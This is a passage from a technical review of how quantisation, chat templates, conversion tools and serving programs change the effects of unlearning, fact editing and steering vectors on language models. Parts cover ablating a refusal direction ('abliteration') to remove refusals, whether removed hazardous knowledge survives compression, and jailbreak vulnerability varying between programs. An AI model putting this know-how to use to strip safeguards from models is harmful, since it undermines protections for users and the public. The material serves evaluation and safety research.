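
In another experiment, RMU withstood 4-bit quantisation without ruining the model. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from Llama-3-8B, which lowered its WMDP score from 58% to 29%. When they combined RMU with 4-bit AWQ, the score was 27% or at most two points higher, depending on which was applied first. AWQ alone left the unmodified model at 57%, so nearly all of RMU's effect survived quantisation.

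Zhang and colleagues attribute Kolbeinsson and colleagues' different conclusions to overlooking whether the model remained useful. That doesn't explain this result, because Kolbeinsson and colleagues did measure general knowledge, using MMLU. The model with both RMU and AWQ scored about 56%, compared with 60% for AWQ alone.

The two RMU experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Kolbeinsson and colleagues |
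|---|---|---|
| Knowledge to remove | Novels learned in a recent fine-tuning run | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity |
| Model | ICLM-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| General ability after RMU | No correct answers about the material to keep | MMLU fell from 62% to 57% |
| 4-bit quantiser | Rounding to nearest | AWQ |
| Test | Continuing a passage, open questions | Four-choice questions |

Any of these could matter, but AWQ alone is an unlikely explanation, since it failed to preserve the effects of other unlearning methods on the news articles. The type of test may matter more, because a model that picks wrong answers on a multiple-choice test might still reveal the knowledge in free text. Neither team ran both kinds of test on the same RMU model, so the 4-bit WMDP scores don't show whether the model would write out knowledge it appears to have lost.

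### Edited facts

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested edited facts as part of a larger study of 417 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression, mostly on Llama-3-8B. They took facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, and averaged results over ten random batches of 50 edits. They made the edits with MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA. For compression, they used GPTQ, AWQ and two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, which set a share of the weights to zero.

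Below are the edit success scores as percentages. Each pair gives the result of editing first, then the result of compressing first.

| Editor | Not quantised | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 3-bit | GPTQ, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99 | 95 / 99 | 79 / 44 | 70 / 100 | 27 / 10 |
| MEMIT | 89 | 93 / 92 | 84 / 81 | 83 / 92 | 35 / 12 |
| LoRA | 100 | 91 / 100 | 58 / 21 | 46 / 100 | 8 / 1 |

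Edits held up well at 8 bits and weakened most between 4 and 2 bits. At 2 bits nearly every edit was lost, but the model itself had also stopped working. Even unedited 2-bit copies scored 24–27% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The results at 3 and 4 bits are more informative, because edits can fail there while the model still works.

When Kolbeinsson and colleagues edited a model and then quantised it to 4 bits, AWQ kept about 91% of the effect of LoRA edits and GPTQ kept 57%. For MEMIT edits, GPTQ kept 94% and AWQ kept slightly more than 100%. MEMIT's success rate also rose from 89% to 94% when the model was quantised to 8 bits, so differences of a few points may be chance. An unedited model gave the new answers only 1–2% of the time at these precisions, so the retained effect is close to the edited model's score after quantisation divided by its score before.

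These edits survived far better than most of the unlearning in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and large weight changes don't always explain why. Kolbeinsson and colleagues fine-tuned for 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. If they used an optimiser such as Adam, which moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each training step, few weights can have moved by much more than 0.00025. On a grid with steps of 0.01, that is a twentieth of half a step. AWQ still kept about 96% of the effect, which is further evidence that quantisation doesn't simply erase small updates.

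After quantisation, an edited model may still answer the original question correctly but do worse when the question is reworded. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also tested each edit on ten rewordings of its question. Edits made by fine-tuning scored 82% on the reworded questions before quantisation, 79% after 4-bit AWQ and 60% after 4-bit GPTQ. Edits made with LoRA scored 71%, 60% and 41%.

The paper's test of whether edits leave other answers unchanged is much harder to use. It requires the model to give the expected answer to random, unedited questions, and the original model scored only 4%. Because the score could drop by at most 4 percentage points from there, it can't show whether quantising an edited model damages unrelated facts.

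AWQ's advantage over GPTQ may not carry over to other setups. The 4-bit GPTQ copy of the unedited model had a perplexity of 9.97 on Wikipedia text, compared with 5.91 for AWQ and 5.54 for the original. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Strangely, the 3-bit GPTQ copy did better than the 4-bit one, at 8.60. A fault or an unlucky choice of settings in the 4-bit run could explain some of the lost edits. These losses barely showed in MMLU scores, which after LoRA editing were 59% for the AWQ model and 58% for the GPTQ model.

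### Does the order matter?

At 4 bits with GPTQ, editing the model before quantising it worked better than the reverse order for all three editors. The margin was wide for fine-tuning and LoRA but only 3 points for MEMIT. With AWQ, quantising first worked better for fine-tuning and LoRA, and the order made almost no difference for MEMIT.

These tools can't usually edit a quantised model directly, so when Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed first, they then expanded the compressed weights, edited them and compressed them again with the same method. The edit therefore started from weights already rounded to the values the quantised format allows, as when someone merges an adapter into a 4-bit base model.

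When Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed a model to 3 bits with AWQ, edited it with LoRA and compressed it again, edit success was 100%, compared with 46% when they edited first and compressed once. This is surprising because both routes should end with AWQ rounding the edited weights, and the extra rounding ought not to help. AWQ might choose different scales the second time, but the paper doesn't establish the cause. Anyone relying on this order first needs to check that the scores come from the model as stored after the second compression.

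For unlearning, Kolbeinsson and colleagues generally recommend the opposite order, with compression last. For RMU, the order made little difference with 4-bit AWQ, but with GPTQ the WMDP score was 18 percentage points worse when the model was compressed first.

Two measures summarise each combination. *Order-free error* is 1 minus the better of the scores from the two orders, so it shows how well the combination can work. *Order sensitivity* is the absolute difference between the two scores. For fine-tuned edits with 4-bit GPTQ, the scores of 0.79 and 0.44 give an order-free error of 0.21 and an order sensitivity of about 0.35. The formula printed in the paper takes the worse score, but the text and the published results use the better one. For someone who has already chosen an order, the score for that order is more useful than order-free error, which may be based on the other order.

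The effect of order also varies between models. For MEMIT with 4-bit AWQ, the order changed edit success by 1 percentage point on Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, but by 11 points on Mistral-7B. The effect varied more with pruning. On Llama-3-8B, edit success was 70% when Wanda removed 25% of the weights after MEMIT editing, and 95% when it removed them before. On the other two models, the order made almost no difference.

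Adding a third step can change the result again. Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined MEMIT (editing), RMU (unlearning) and Wanda (pruning) in all six orders on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. On the instruction-tuned model, pruning, editing and then unlearning gave 99.1% edit success, while the reverse order gave 74.8%. On the base model, the same two sequences gave 95.9% and 94.7%, so an order that preserves edits on one version of a model may not preserve them as well on another.

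## Using a steering vector on a quantised model

When a hook adds a steering vector while the model runs, quantising the weights leaves the vector unchanged because it isn't stored in them. But a quantised model computes slightly different activations, and its later layers respond to them differently, so the same vector could have a weaker, stronger or different effect.

Someone who wants to steer a quantised model can reuse the vector computed at full precision (a transferred vector) or compute a new one by running the same prompts through the quantised model (a refitted vector). If transferred vectors work, a researcher can publish a single vector for all copies of the model. If only refitted vectors work, each quantised copy needs its own.

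Refitting gives a different vector only if quantisation affects the two sets of prompts differently on average. Suppose quantisation changes the activation for a prompt x by D(x). The usual method subtracts the second set's average activation from the first's, so the refitted vector differs from the original by the average of D over the first set minus its average over the second. Any error common to all prompts cancels. Because D varies from prompt to prompt, the refitted vector can be a noisier estimate.

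### Refitted vectors at three precisions

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) refitted vectors on four instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They ran each model in 16-bit, INT8 and NF4 form. One vector, tested on every model except Gemma, changed how positive the text sounded. The other changed the length of the model's step-by-step reasoning. They repeated each test five times with fresh prompts.

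The main question was whether steering does more damage to a quantised model's other abilities than to the original's, as measured on 200 GSM8K problems. Comparing the models at the same steering strength could give the wrong answer. Suppose a strength of 4 shifts the original model's sentiment by 40 points and lowers its GSM8K score by 4 points, but shifts the quantised model's sentiment by only 20 points and lowers its score by 2. The quantised model loses fewer points, but steering also has half the effect on its sentiment. At a strength that shifts its sentiment by 40 points, it might lose 4 points on GSM8K, as the original does, or it might lose 10.

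Bhandari and Wade therefore compared the models at equal behavioural effect. They took a target from the 16-bit run, usually half of the largest effect they saw, and found the steering strength at which each model reached it. They then calculated how much steering at that strength lowered each model's GSM8K score.

For sentiment, steering lowered the 16-bit models' scores by 2 to 5 percentage points. The table shows how much more it lowered the quantised models' scores, in percentage points with 90% intervals. A negative figure means that the quantised model's score fell by less.

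| Model | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to +1.6) | +1.4 (−1.6 to +4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 (−3.9 to +6.3) | +1.2 (−5.5 to +7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to +2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| All three | −1.0 (−2.6 to +0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to +3.3) |

Before collecting data, Bhandari and Wade decided to treat differences of up to 3 points as unimportant. The combined INT8 interval lies inside that margin, so they call the result "equivalent". The NF4 interval extends beyond the margin on both sides, so they call that result "inconclusive". They present both verdicts as descriptive because their planned test needs 12 combinations of model and behaviour, and these results cover three.

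A margin of 3 points is generous when steering causes a loss of only 2 to 5 points. The INT8 result is stronger than the margin requires, since its interval excludes an extra loss of more than 0.7 points. The NF4 interval does not rule out a doubling of the loss. The NF4 average also combines changes in opposite directions, because Mistral loses much less than at 16 bits and the other two models lose slightly more.

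The comparison makes the effects equal by design, so these figures don't measure how much of the effect remains after quantisation. To reach the target effect, the quantised models needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the 16-bit strength, with some needing less and others more. If the effect were proportional to strength, keeping the original strength would produce roughly 89–135% of the intended effect. The strength may therefore need retuning for each quantised copy.

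The choice of ability test also matters. Bhandari and Wade had planned to use MMLU, but the scores stayed flat however strongly they steered. Their hook applies the vector only at the last token position, and their MMLU test takes the answer from a single pass through the model, so the vector acted just once per question, whereas in a GSM8K solution it acts at every generated token. When they steered all positions, the MMLU score fell from 80% to 36%.

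### When the outputs collapse

The results for reasoning length showed a flaw in the equal-effect method. Bhandari and Wade measured reasoning length as the median number of tokens in outputs that ended normally. An output failed if, for example, it got stuck repeating itself or had not ended after 2,048 tokens.

In Qwen, raising the steering strength from 0 to 40 lengthened the median output from 203 to 258 tokens. At higher strengths, outputs began running on towards the length limit, and eventually none ended normally. Steering in the other direction shortened outputs by at most 12–30%, depending on the model, before the models returned nothing. The pattern was broadly the same at all three precisions.

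The analysis recorded a length of zero when every output failed. It set the target halfway between the unsteered length of 203 tokens and the result furthest from it. Zero is further from 203 than 258 is, so the target became about 102 tokens, which makes no sense for a vector that is supposed to lengthen the output. The curve passes through 102 only where it drops from the last working strength to the first one at which every output fails, so the GSM8K score there mostly reflects the collapse.

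Bhandari and Wade accept a target only if steering to it lowers the 16-bit model's score by less than 10 points. Only 3 of the 20 runs at 16 bits had such a target. The average drop was 8 points where fewer than 5% of outputs failed near the chosen strength, and 53 points where at least 30% failed.

Their fix is to drop every strength at which more than 10% of outputs fail, then choose the target again. With the Qwen figures above, the furthest result becomes 258 and the halfway target becomes about 231, which the model reaches while still working normally. For each model, three to five of the five 16-bit runs then passed. The estimated loss was 0.6 points for Qwen and slightly over 2 for each of the others.

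The corrected results still don't show whether changing the length lowers GSM8K scores more after quantisation. Llama's drop grew to 23 points under INT8, but the standard deviation between runs was 33 points. Bhandari and Wade had chosen where to run GSM8K using the faulty targets. For Qwen and Gemma, the nearest GSM8K measurements were two to four steps away from the corrected strengths, so they had to interpolate. They don't claim equivalence for length.

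### Measuring the unsteered quantised model

Quantisation can do more damage than steering. Before any steering, Mistral's GSM8K score was 54.5% at 16 bits, 48.0% in INT8 and 36.5% in NF4. The separate sentiment runs gave nearly the same figures. NF4 lowered the other models' scores by much less, 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.1 for Llama and 5.0 for Gemma.

A tester who compared the steered NF4 Mistral with the original unsteered model would blame steering for an 18-point loss caused by quantisation. The NF4 model's low starting score also makes Mistral's result in the table harder to interpret. Bhandari and Wade suggest that steering lowered the NF4 model's score less partly because it had fewer points left to lose. Having fewer points to lose could bring the loss closer to zero, but it can't explain a gain. A loss 8 points smaller than the 16-bit loss of 2 to 5 points would mean that steering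 raised the NF4 model's score by 3 to 6 points. The interval is wide enough to allow a small loss instead, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The scoring rule can change the baseline too. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) reports two GSM8K scores for llama.cpp's formats of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With flexible extraction of the answer, the Q4_K_M copy scored 77.4% and the Q5_0 copy 79.1%. With strict matching, which requires a set answer format, they scored 14.5% and 37.7%. The 23-point gap under strict matching seems to come mostly from how the models formatted their answers. Bhandari and Wade had a similar problem when their first scoring program marked 1,644 correct answers as wrong, and they rescored every sentiment run with the corrected program.

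### Whether the direction moved

Bhandari and Wade also compared the refitted vectors with their 16-bit counterparts. The cosine similarities were 0.989 to 0.998 for INT8 and 0.945 to 0.990 for NF4. Under NF4, Llama had the lowest values and Gemma the highest. A cosine of 0.945 is an angle of about 19 degrees, which means the component perpendicular to the original direction is about a third of the vector's length. Bhandari and Wade conclude that the direction survives quantisation.

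A cosine is hard to judge without knowing how well two estimates from the same model would agree. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for this. Take n prompts of each kind, split them into two halves and compute a vector from each half. The expected cosine between the two vectors is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d.

Here d is the number of entries in an activation, and ρ is the distance between the two sets' average activations divided by the typical spread of one entry within a set. Varshney measured ρ at about 61 in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where d is 1,536. With 89 prompts of each kind and no quantisation, κ is 218 and the expected cosine is 0.982.

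*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports a cosine of 0.996 between Llama-2-7B's refusal directions before and after quantisation. Varshney points out that the paper reports this figure without the number of prompts. If Llama-2-7B separated the two kinds of prompt about as well as Qwen does, 512 prompts of each kind would give an expected cosine of 0.992 to 0.997 from sampling alone. The reported 0.996 could therefore be above or below the cosine expected from sampling alone.

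Varshney then simulated the quantisation of Qwen2.5-1.5B and refitted its refusal direction. The refitted direction had a cosine with the original of 0.9999 in INT8 and 0.9647 in 4-bit form. Directions fitted on two halves of the prompts, both run through the 4-bit model, had an average cosine of 0.980 with each other, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Since 0.9647 is more than two standard deviations lower, Varshney concludes that 4-bit rounding rotated the direction. For INT8, Varshney concludes only that the test detected no rotation.

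Making this comparison inside the quantised model matters because quantisation can make the estimate noisier without moving the true direction. Bhandari and Wade don't report this comparison, so their lowest cosines could come from a real rotation, a noisier estimate or both.

The original vector may still work even if quantisation has rotated the direction. Varshney also transferred the full-precision direction to the quantised models and generated 45,000 outputs across settings. The paper reports that ablating this direction removed a large share of refusals at every precision. It withholds the rates because the refusal detector looked for set phrases and nobody had checked it against human judgement.

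Adding the direction was more sensitive to steering strength. With one way of scaling the vector, a strength of 1 made the model refuse nearly all harmless prompts, while a strength of 4 produced no refusals, possibly because the stronger steering had made the output incoherent. The pattern was the same at every precision.

### Transferred and refitted vectors compared

In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) compared transferred and refitted interventions meant to make two base models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, write less toxic text. The simplest was a single steering vector pointing from toxic comments towards non-toxic ones.

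Makarov also tested maps that can push different tokens in different directions. The program sorts the activations of toxic comments into clusters and computes a displacement for each cluster. Each token receives a mixture of these displacements. In the "selective" map, which has 32 clusters, the clusters nearest the token have the most weight. Makarov fitted the maps on 4,000 comments and tested them on 3,000 toxic prompts, using a classifier to estimate the probability that each continuation was toxic.

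The table shows what quantisation changed before any steering. The map row covers clustered maps with a broader mixture than the selective one.

| | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average activation | 2–3% | 7–11% |
| Shift in a map's average push after refitting | 2–3% | 11–13% |
| Change in unsteered toxicity | Not significant | +8% on Gemma, +12% on Granite |

The single vector moved about as far under NF4 as these maps did, and the selective map moved by 11–16%. NF4 moved the broader maps two to four times as far as they moved when Makarov refitted them at full precision with other random seeds or with 80% of the data. But Makarov estimates that the NF4 shift was only 0.7 to 1.5 times as large as the shift that a completely new sample of comments would have caused.

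The rise in unsteered toxicity remained significant after correction for multiple tests on Granite but not on Gemma. The NF4 models' output was also slightly more repetitive, which may explain part of the rise.

At a strength of 3, the selective map reduced toxicity by 88–92% compared with the unsteered model at the same precision. That range covers transferred maps in INT8 and NF4, and refitted maps in NF4. Makarov's full-precision scores give a reduction of about 91% on both models, so the map removed nearly the same share of toxicity after quantisation.

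The retained effect under NF4 is higher, at roughly 104–113%, because it compares points removed and the NF4 models had more toxicity to remove. This doesn't necessarily mean the steered NF4 model is less toxic. On Granite, the average toxicity score after steering was about 0.020 at full precision. If the map removed only 88% of the toxicity under NF4, the score would be about 0.029.

Transferring the intervention worked about as well as refitting it. Under NF4, Makarov found no significant difference in toxicity between the transferred and refitted versions of the single vector, the selective map or a simpler clustered map at any of three strengths. This wasn't an equivalence test, but the 95% intervals limit any extra toxicity from transfer to 14% of the toxicity that remains with the single vector. At a strength of 3, that is at most about 0.003 on Gemma and 0.007 on Granite.

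One map, which ignored cluster sizes, did worse when refitted, leaving significantly more toxicity than its transferred version in four of six comparisons. This map was already unstable at full precision, where changing the random seed alone moved its average push by 12–29%. Makarov refitted each map only once, so the difference may come from an unlucky refit rather than quantisation. A tester can check for this by refitting several times at full precision before refitting on the quantised model.

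At full precision, the single vector at a strength of 3 also made the continuations less fluent, raising their perplexity by about a third. Makarov compared the fluency of the maps at equal toxicity only at full precision, so the quantised results show that toxicity fell but not how much fluency was lost. Bhandari and Wade measured the loss of fluency, but only for refitted vectors.

The toxicity classifier's training data came from the same collection of comments as the data for fitting the maps, so the maps may partly remove what this classifier detects. At full precision, the selective map's advantage over the single vector also appeared with two other classifiers on Granite, but with only one of them on Gemma. The toxicity scores also cover only continuations of at most 50 tokens.

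### Quantised activations, GGUF files and larger models

The evidence so far comes mostly from models with at most 9 billion parameters and from formats that quantise only the weights. It covers sentiment, length, toxicity and, less directly, refusal.

Quantising activations could affect steering differently from quantising weights, because it rounds the steered activation itself. Suppose the largest entry in a layer's input is 100 and an 8-bit format covers the range from −100 to 100 in steps of about 0.79. A steering vector that adds 0.2 to every entry would change the stored value of only about a quarter of them, each by a full step. As with quantised weights, the steering effect is preserved on average but becomes noisier.

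Makarov's INT8 results provide some evidence on this. Steering still worked with LLM.int8(), a method from the bitsandbytes library that, according to Makarov, multiplies most activation columns in 8 bits. Bhandari and Wade used the same library and describe their INT8 setup as "LLM.int8()-style" but weight-only, with activations in 16 bits. If they used the standard method, their INT8 models also had partly quantised activations. They didn't test formats that quantise all activations to 8 or 4 bits, or weights rounded with GPTQ or AWQ.

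llama.cpp includes a tool that fits a steering vector directly on a quantised GGUF model, so users can easily refit a vector on the file they run. Its documentation gives an example with a Q4_K_M file but no comparison with a vector fitted on the full-precision model. Neither steering study used GGUF files.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) includes a small check on larger models that compares the effect of ablating a direction in bf16 and NF4 copies of each model. Ablation raised perplexity by 7.4% in bf16 and 12.8% in NF4 for Qwen2.5-14B, by 2.6% and 1.8% for Qwen2.5-32B, and by 5.0% and 4.1% for Qwen3-14B. This side effect was similar in both formats for two of the three models. Perplexity doesn't measure whether the ablation changed the intended behaviour equally well in both formats.

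Some steering vectors come from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) examined how simulated rounding of the weights affects these features. According to Varshney's summary, 7-bit rounding could degrade 18.7% of the active features. The study does not show whether that damage changes the effect of steering with those features.

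## Template, tokenizer, conversion tool and serving program

Two copies of a model with the same intended weights can behave differently. The template and tokenizer determine which tokens the model receives, the conversion tool determines which numbers are stored in the file, and the serving program selects output tokens using its own arithmetic and default settings.

A fair comparison between a modified model and its original needs the same packaging for both. But usually a company publishes the original, and someone else publishes the modified copy with their own version of the tokenizer and template.

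### A study that caught two packaging faults

"Abliteration" is the popular name for ablating a refusal direction in a model's weights. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) examined whether it changes anything besides refusals, using a simulated investment fund on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. The model read fixed briefs from analysts and a debate transcript, then predicted whether a stock would rise or fall over the next week. It also stated its confidence and wrote a one-sentence "confession" giving the case against its decision.

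Fafuła tested Google's Gemma-4-26B, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and huihui-ai's abliterated copy of each. Each model made five predictions a week for each of 60 stocks over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 across the four models. The original models never refused the task, so abliteration had no refusals to remove.

An earlier pilot compared two NVFP4 copies made with different quantisation tools, and the pair also involved a router spliced in afterwards and a locally patched chat template. Low-confidence answers disappeared, which suggested that abliteration had removed the model's expressed doubt, but the tools, router or template could also have caused the change.

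Fafuła set the pilot aside and started again with the published bf16 checkpoints. All four models ran in the same version of vLLM with the same settings and prompt.

| Measure | Gemma: original → abliterated | Qwen: original → abliterated |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the stock would rise | up 12.2 points | up 7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | down 0.008 | up 0.109 |
| Answers with confidence of 0.60 or less | 16% → 30% | about 0% in both |
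| Uncertainty words per 100 words of confession | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Words such as "although" per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |
| Both kinds of word together | 4.47 → 4.90 | 4.74 → 3.57 |

On Gemma, low-confidence answers nearly doubled instead of disappearing. Uncertainty words became rarer in both abliterated models, consistent with the pilot, but words of concession became more common. Expressed doubt, counting both kinds of words, rose on Gemma and fell on Qwen.

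The pilot's predictions were also much less stable. Its five samples for the same stock and week disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5–9% in the bf16 runs. Fafuła attributes most of this to a more complex prompt and to noise from 4-bit activations. The rerun shows that the pilot's conclusion was unreliable, but not how much of the error came from the quantisers, since the prompt, the router and the template may all have contributed.

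The first bf16 run was also faulty, because the abliterated Gemma came with an older chat template that mishandled the program's message format. The model therefore received its system prompt inside a programming-style list, with line breaks written as the literal characters `\n`.

Fafuła found this by comparing the files of each pair, rendering the prompts and checking them against the token count logged for every request. Fafuła then discarded the run and collected all 5,400 of that model's decisions again with the original Gemma's template, after which the rendered prompts matched byte for byte. The evidence for the shift towards optimism was stronger in the rerun, so the garbled prompt may have hidden part of the effect, but Fafuła doesn't report the discarded figures.

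The template files for the two Qwen models also differed, but they produced identical prompts, and the token counts matched in all 1,080 combinations of stock and week. Comparing only the template files would have wrongly indicated that the prompts differed.

The paper is a single-author draft, version 0.5, from July 2026. It covers one task in Polish and one developer's abliterated models. Fafuła registered the optimism prediction in advance, but chose the 0.60 threshold and fixed the list of doubt words after collecting data. Fafuła concludes that toolchain artifacts are "the rule, not the exception" in studies of community checkpoints. Two faults in one research project are too few to support that conclusion, though they are a good reason to check for such artifacts.

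### What the model reads

A single extra token can lower a model's scores. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models in five serving programs and compared the results with those from Hugging Face's transformers library. They used the same GPU, 16-bit weights and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. They applied the chat template themselves so that the programs wouldn't use different ones.

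Ollama, a popular program built on llama.cpp, still added a beginning-of-text token to the prompt. Removing it raised accuracy on GSM8K by 8.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.4 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Another program, LMDeploy, added the token only for the DeepSeek model, and removing it raised accuracy by 4.7 points. Qwen3-4B was unaffected because its template doesn't use this token.

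Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, isolated prompt handling more directly. They ran three small models through transformers and then through LangChain, an application toolkit, using the same in-memory copy of each model. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores changed by an average of 0.049 for Llama-3.2-1B but only 0.002 for Gemma-3-1B.

A template may also insert a default system prompt when the user sends none. A researcher who always supplies a system prompt would never test this default, although many users would run the model with it. A default that includes an instruction to be cautious, for example, could make a refusal intervention look stronger for those users than it did in the research.

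Tokenizer changes can affect a hook even when the text looks identical. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortens the reasoning of Qwen3 models by adding a steering vector at paragraph breaks. Its hook acts on any single token that contains at least two newline characters, such as a full stop joined to a blank line. If a revised tokenizer split every blank line into two one-newline tokens, the hook would never act. Template changes cause a similar problem for vectors meant for the last token of a prompt, because an extra newline at the end of the template changes which token is last.

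Comparing token counts is a quick first check, as in Fafuła's study. But two different prompts can have the same number of tokens, so the full sequences of token IDs have to match.

### Settings the tester didn't choose

When a tester leaves a setting out, the serving program fills it in. Masoudian and colleagues list the defaults that applied in their tests:

| Model and program | Temperature | Repetition penalty | Most new tokens |
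|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, transformers | 0.6 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, vLLM | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Ollama | 0.8 | 1.1 | no limit |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, transformers | 0.7 | 1.1 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, vLLM | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Ollama | 0.8 | 1.1 | no limit |

A higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random. A limit of 16 tokens can cut off an answer before the behaviour appears, so a test might score a harmful reply as harmless.

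A repetition penalty above 1 makes the model less likely to reuse tokens, which is a problem in maths because solutions have to repeat numbers. Pape and colleagues found that changing Ollama's penalty from 1.1 to 1.0 raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K accuracy by 11.7 points and Llama's by 1.7.

These defaults explain most of the largest gaps in the study. Llama scored 84.2% in transformers and 74.3% in Ollama, a gap of 9.9 points. The separate gains from removing the extra token and the penalty add up to 10.0 points. For DeepSeek, the gap was 16.6 points and the gains add up to 19.0, so the two corrections probably overlap.

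Masoudian and colleagues found that vLLM's greedy scores nearly matched those of transformers on Llama and Gemma but differed by 0.025 on average on Qwen. They attribute the difference to vLLM's kernels. But greedy decoding doesn't switch off the repetition penalty, and the two programs' default penalties differ only for Qwen. The settings listed for the greedy runs don't include a repetition penalty. If the defaults stayed in force, they could account for some or all of the difference. Repeating the greedy runs with the same penalty in both programs would show whether they do.

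### Files from different tools

The same quantisation recipe can produce different files on different computers. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) built the same release of llama.cpp for an Apple M4 and for an x86 Linux machine. Repeated runs on one machine gave identical files, but the two machines' files differed because compilers may combine a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. Turning this off with a compiler flag removed the difference. A file that doesn't match byte for byte may therefore come from a correct run on another machine.

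Tools can also use different rounding rules. Li and colleagues found that no two of the NVFP4 outputs they audited were identical, even though all used the same format.

A conversion tool can also undo much of what fine-tuning changed. Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, studied ternary models, in which each weight is −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale. Fine-tuning keeps a higher-precision value for each weight, and the weight changes from 0 to +1 only when that value crosses a threshold.

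The developers' documented export procedures first convert the higher-precision values to bf16. If fine-tuning has moved a value from just below the threshold to just above it, this rounding can move it back, making the exported weight 0 again.

Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned three models on GSM8K and compared each model's accuracy before and after export. The strict score counts an answer only if it follows the marker used in training, while the lenient score takes the last number in the output.

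| Model | Learning rate | Strict score | Change in lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-E-1B | 0.000003125 | 58.8% → 0.8% | −11.7 points |
| Falcon-E-1B | 0.0005 | 15.8% → 16.2% | +0.2 |
| BitCPM-CANN-0.5B | 0.000003125 | 36.1% → 0.4% | −23.0 |
| BitCPM-CANN-0.5B | 0.0001 | 26.4% → 26.6% | +0.2 |
| BitNet 2B-4T | 0.0001 | 58.4% → 30.9% | +7.6 |

In the worst Falcon-E run, the conversion to bf16 reversed 96.3% of the weights that fine-tuning had changed from 0 to −1 or +1. The share of answers in the trained format fell from 97.1% to 21.7%. By the lenient score, the exported model still beat its base by 23.2 points, compared with 35.0 before export, so about two-thirds of the accuracy gain survived. By the strict score, almost all of the gain appeared to be lost.

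Sahai and colleagues chose the lowest learning rate to study this problem and don't present it as typical. At 0.0005, the rate that Falcon-E's developer documents, they detected no loss. Writing the weights used in training directly to the file also avoided the problem, keeping accuracy within a 4-point margin in all three models.

Reproducing an official release doesn't prove that its export is faithful to training. The standard exporter reproduced all four Falcon-E releases byte for byte, but about 1.0–1.8% of the weights in those releases differ from what the training arithmetic gives for the developer's published higher-precision values.

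### Kernels and hosted copies

Serving programs add up the same numbers in different orders, and each order gives slightly different rounding errors. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, such an error can change which one the program picks and therefore the rest of the answer.

Pape and colleagues switched off individual optimisations to measure their effects. One was prefix caching, which stores and reuses calculations for the start of a prompt. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, switching it off raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 3.5 points in Ollama but lowered it by 0.5 points in llama.cpp. They used 198 questions, so 3.5 points is a net change of seven answers. No numerical optimisation consistently raised or lowered accuracy.

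Switching programs can also change safety results. On the JailbreakBench test, the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. Li and colleagues controlled for such differences by comparing each adapter's merged and unmerged forms in the same program.

Users of hosted models often can't see which program or precision a provider uses. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B. Accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 51.0% on the AIME 2025 maths competition and from 80.5% to 86.2% on the HumanEval+ coding test. The paper attributes the AIME gap to faster FP8 versions that some providers sell. It gives the gap as 12.5 points in one place, but the listed scores are 9.5 points apart.

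*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that providers may also put their own safety filters around a model. A filter could block a request before the model sees it, so a refusal rate measured through a hosted service may partly reflect the provider's filter.

### Hooks inside a serving program

Some serving programs can now apply steering while they run. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM that reads the steering vector, layers and strength from a configuration file and lets each request override them. But a hook that works in research code may edit the wrong values in a serving program.

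In research code, a hook on a layer's output usually receives the complete residual stream. Vitenko explains that vLLM keeps it as two tensors, called the hidden state and the residual. The VERS hook therefore adds them before editing.

If x is the residual and m the hidden state, the full stream is x + m. A fixed steering vector v can be added to m alone, because x + (m + αv) equals (x + m) + αv. Ablating m alone is not enough, because it leaves any component that x has along the unwanted direction. If that component is 10 in x and 2 in m, the full stream keeps 10 when it should have 0.

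VERS would also fail if its hook read only m, because it scales the steering vector to the length of the current stream. Suppose the full stream has length 900 and m has length 100. At strength 1, the hook should add a vector of length 900 but would add one of length 100. The steering would be one-ninth as strong as intended, although the program would still run normally.

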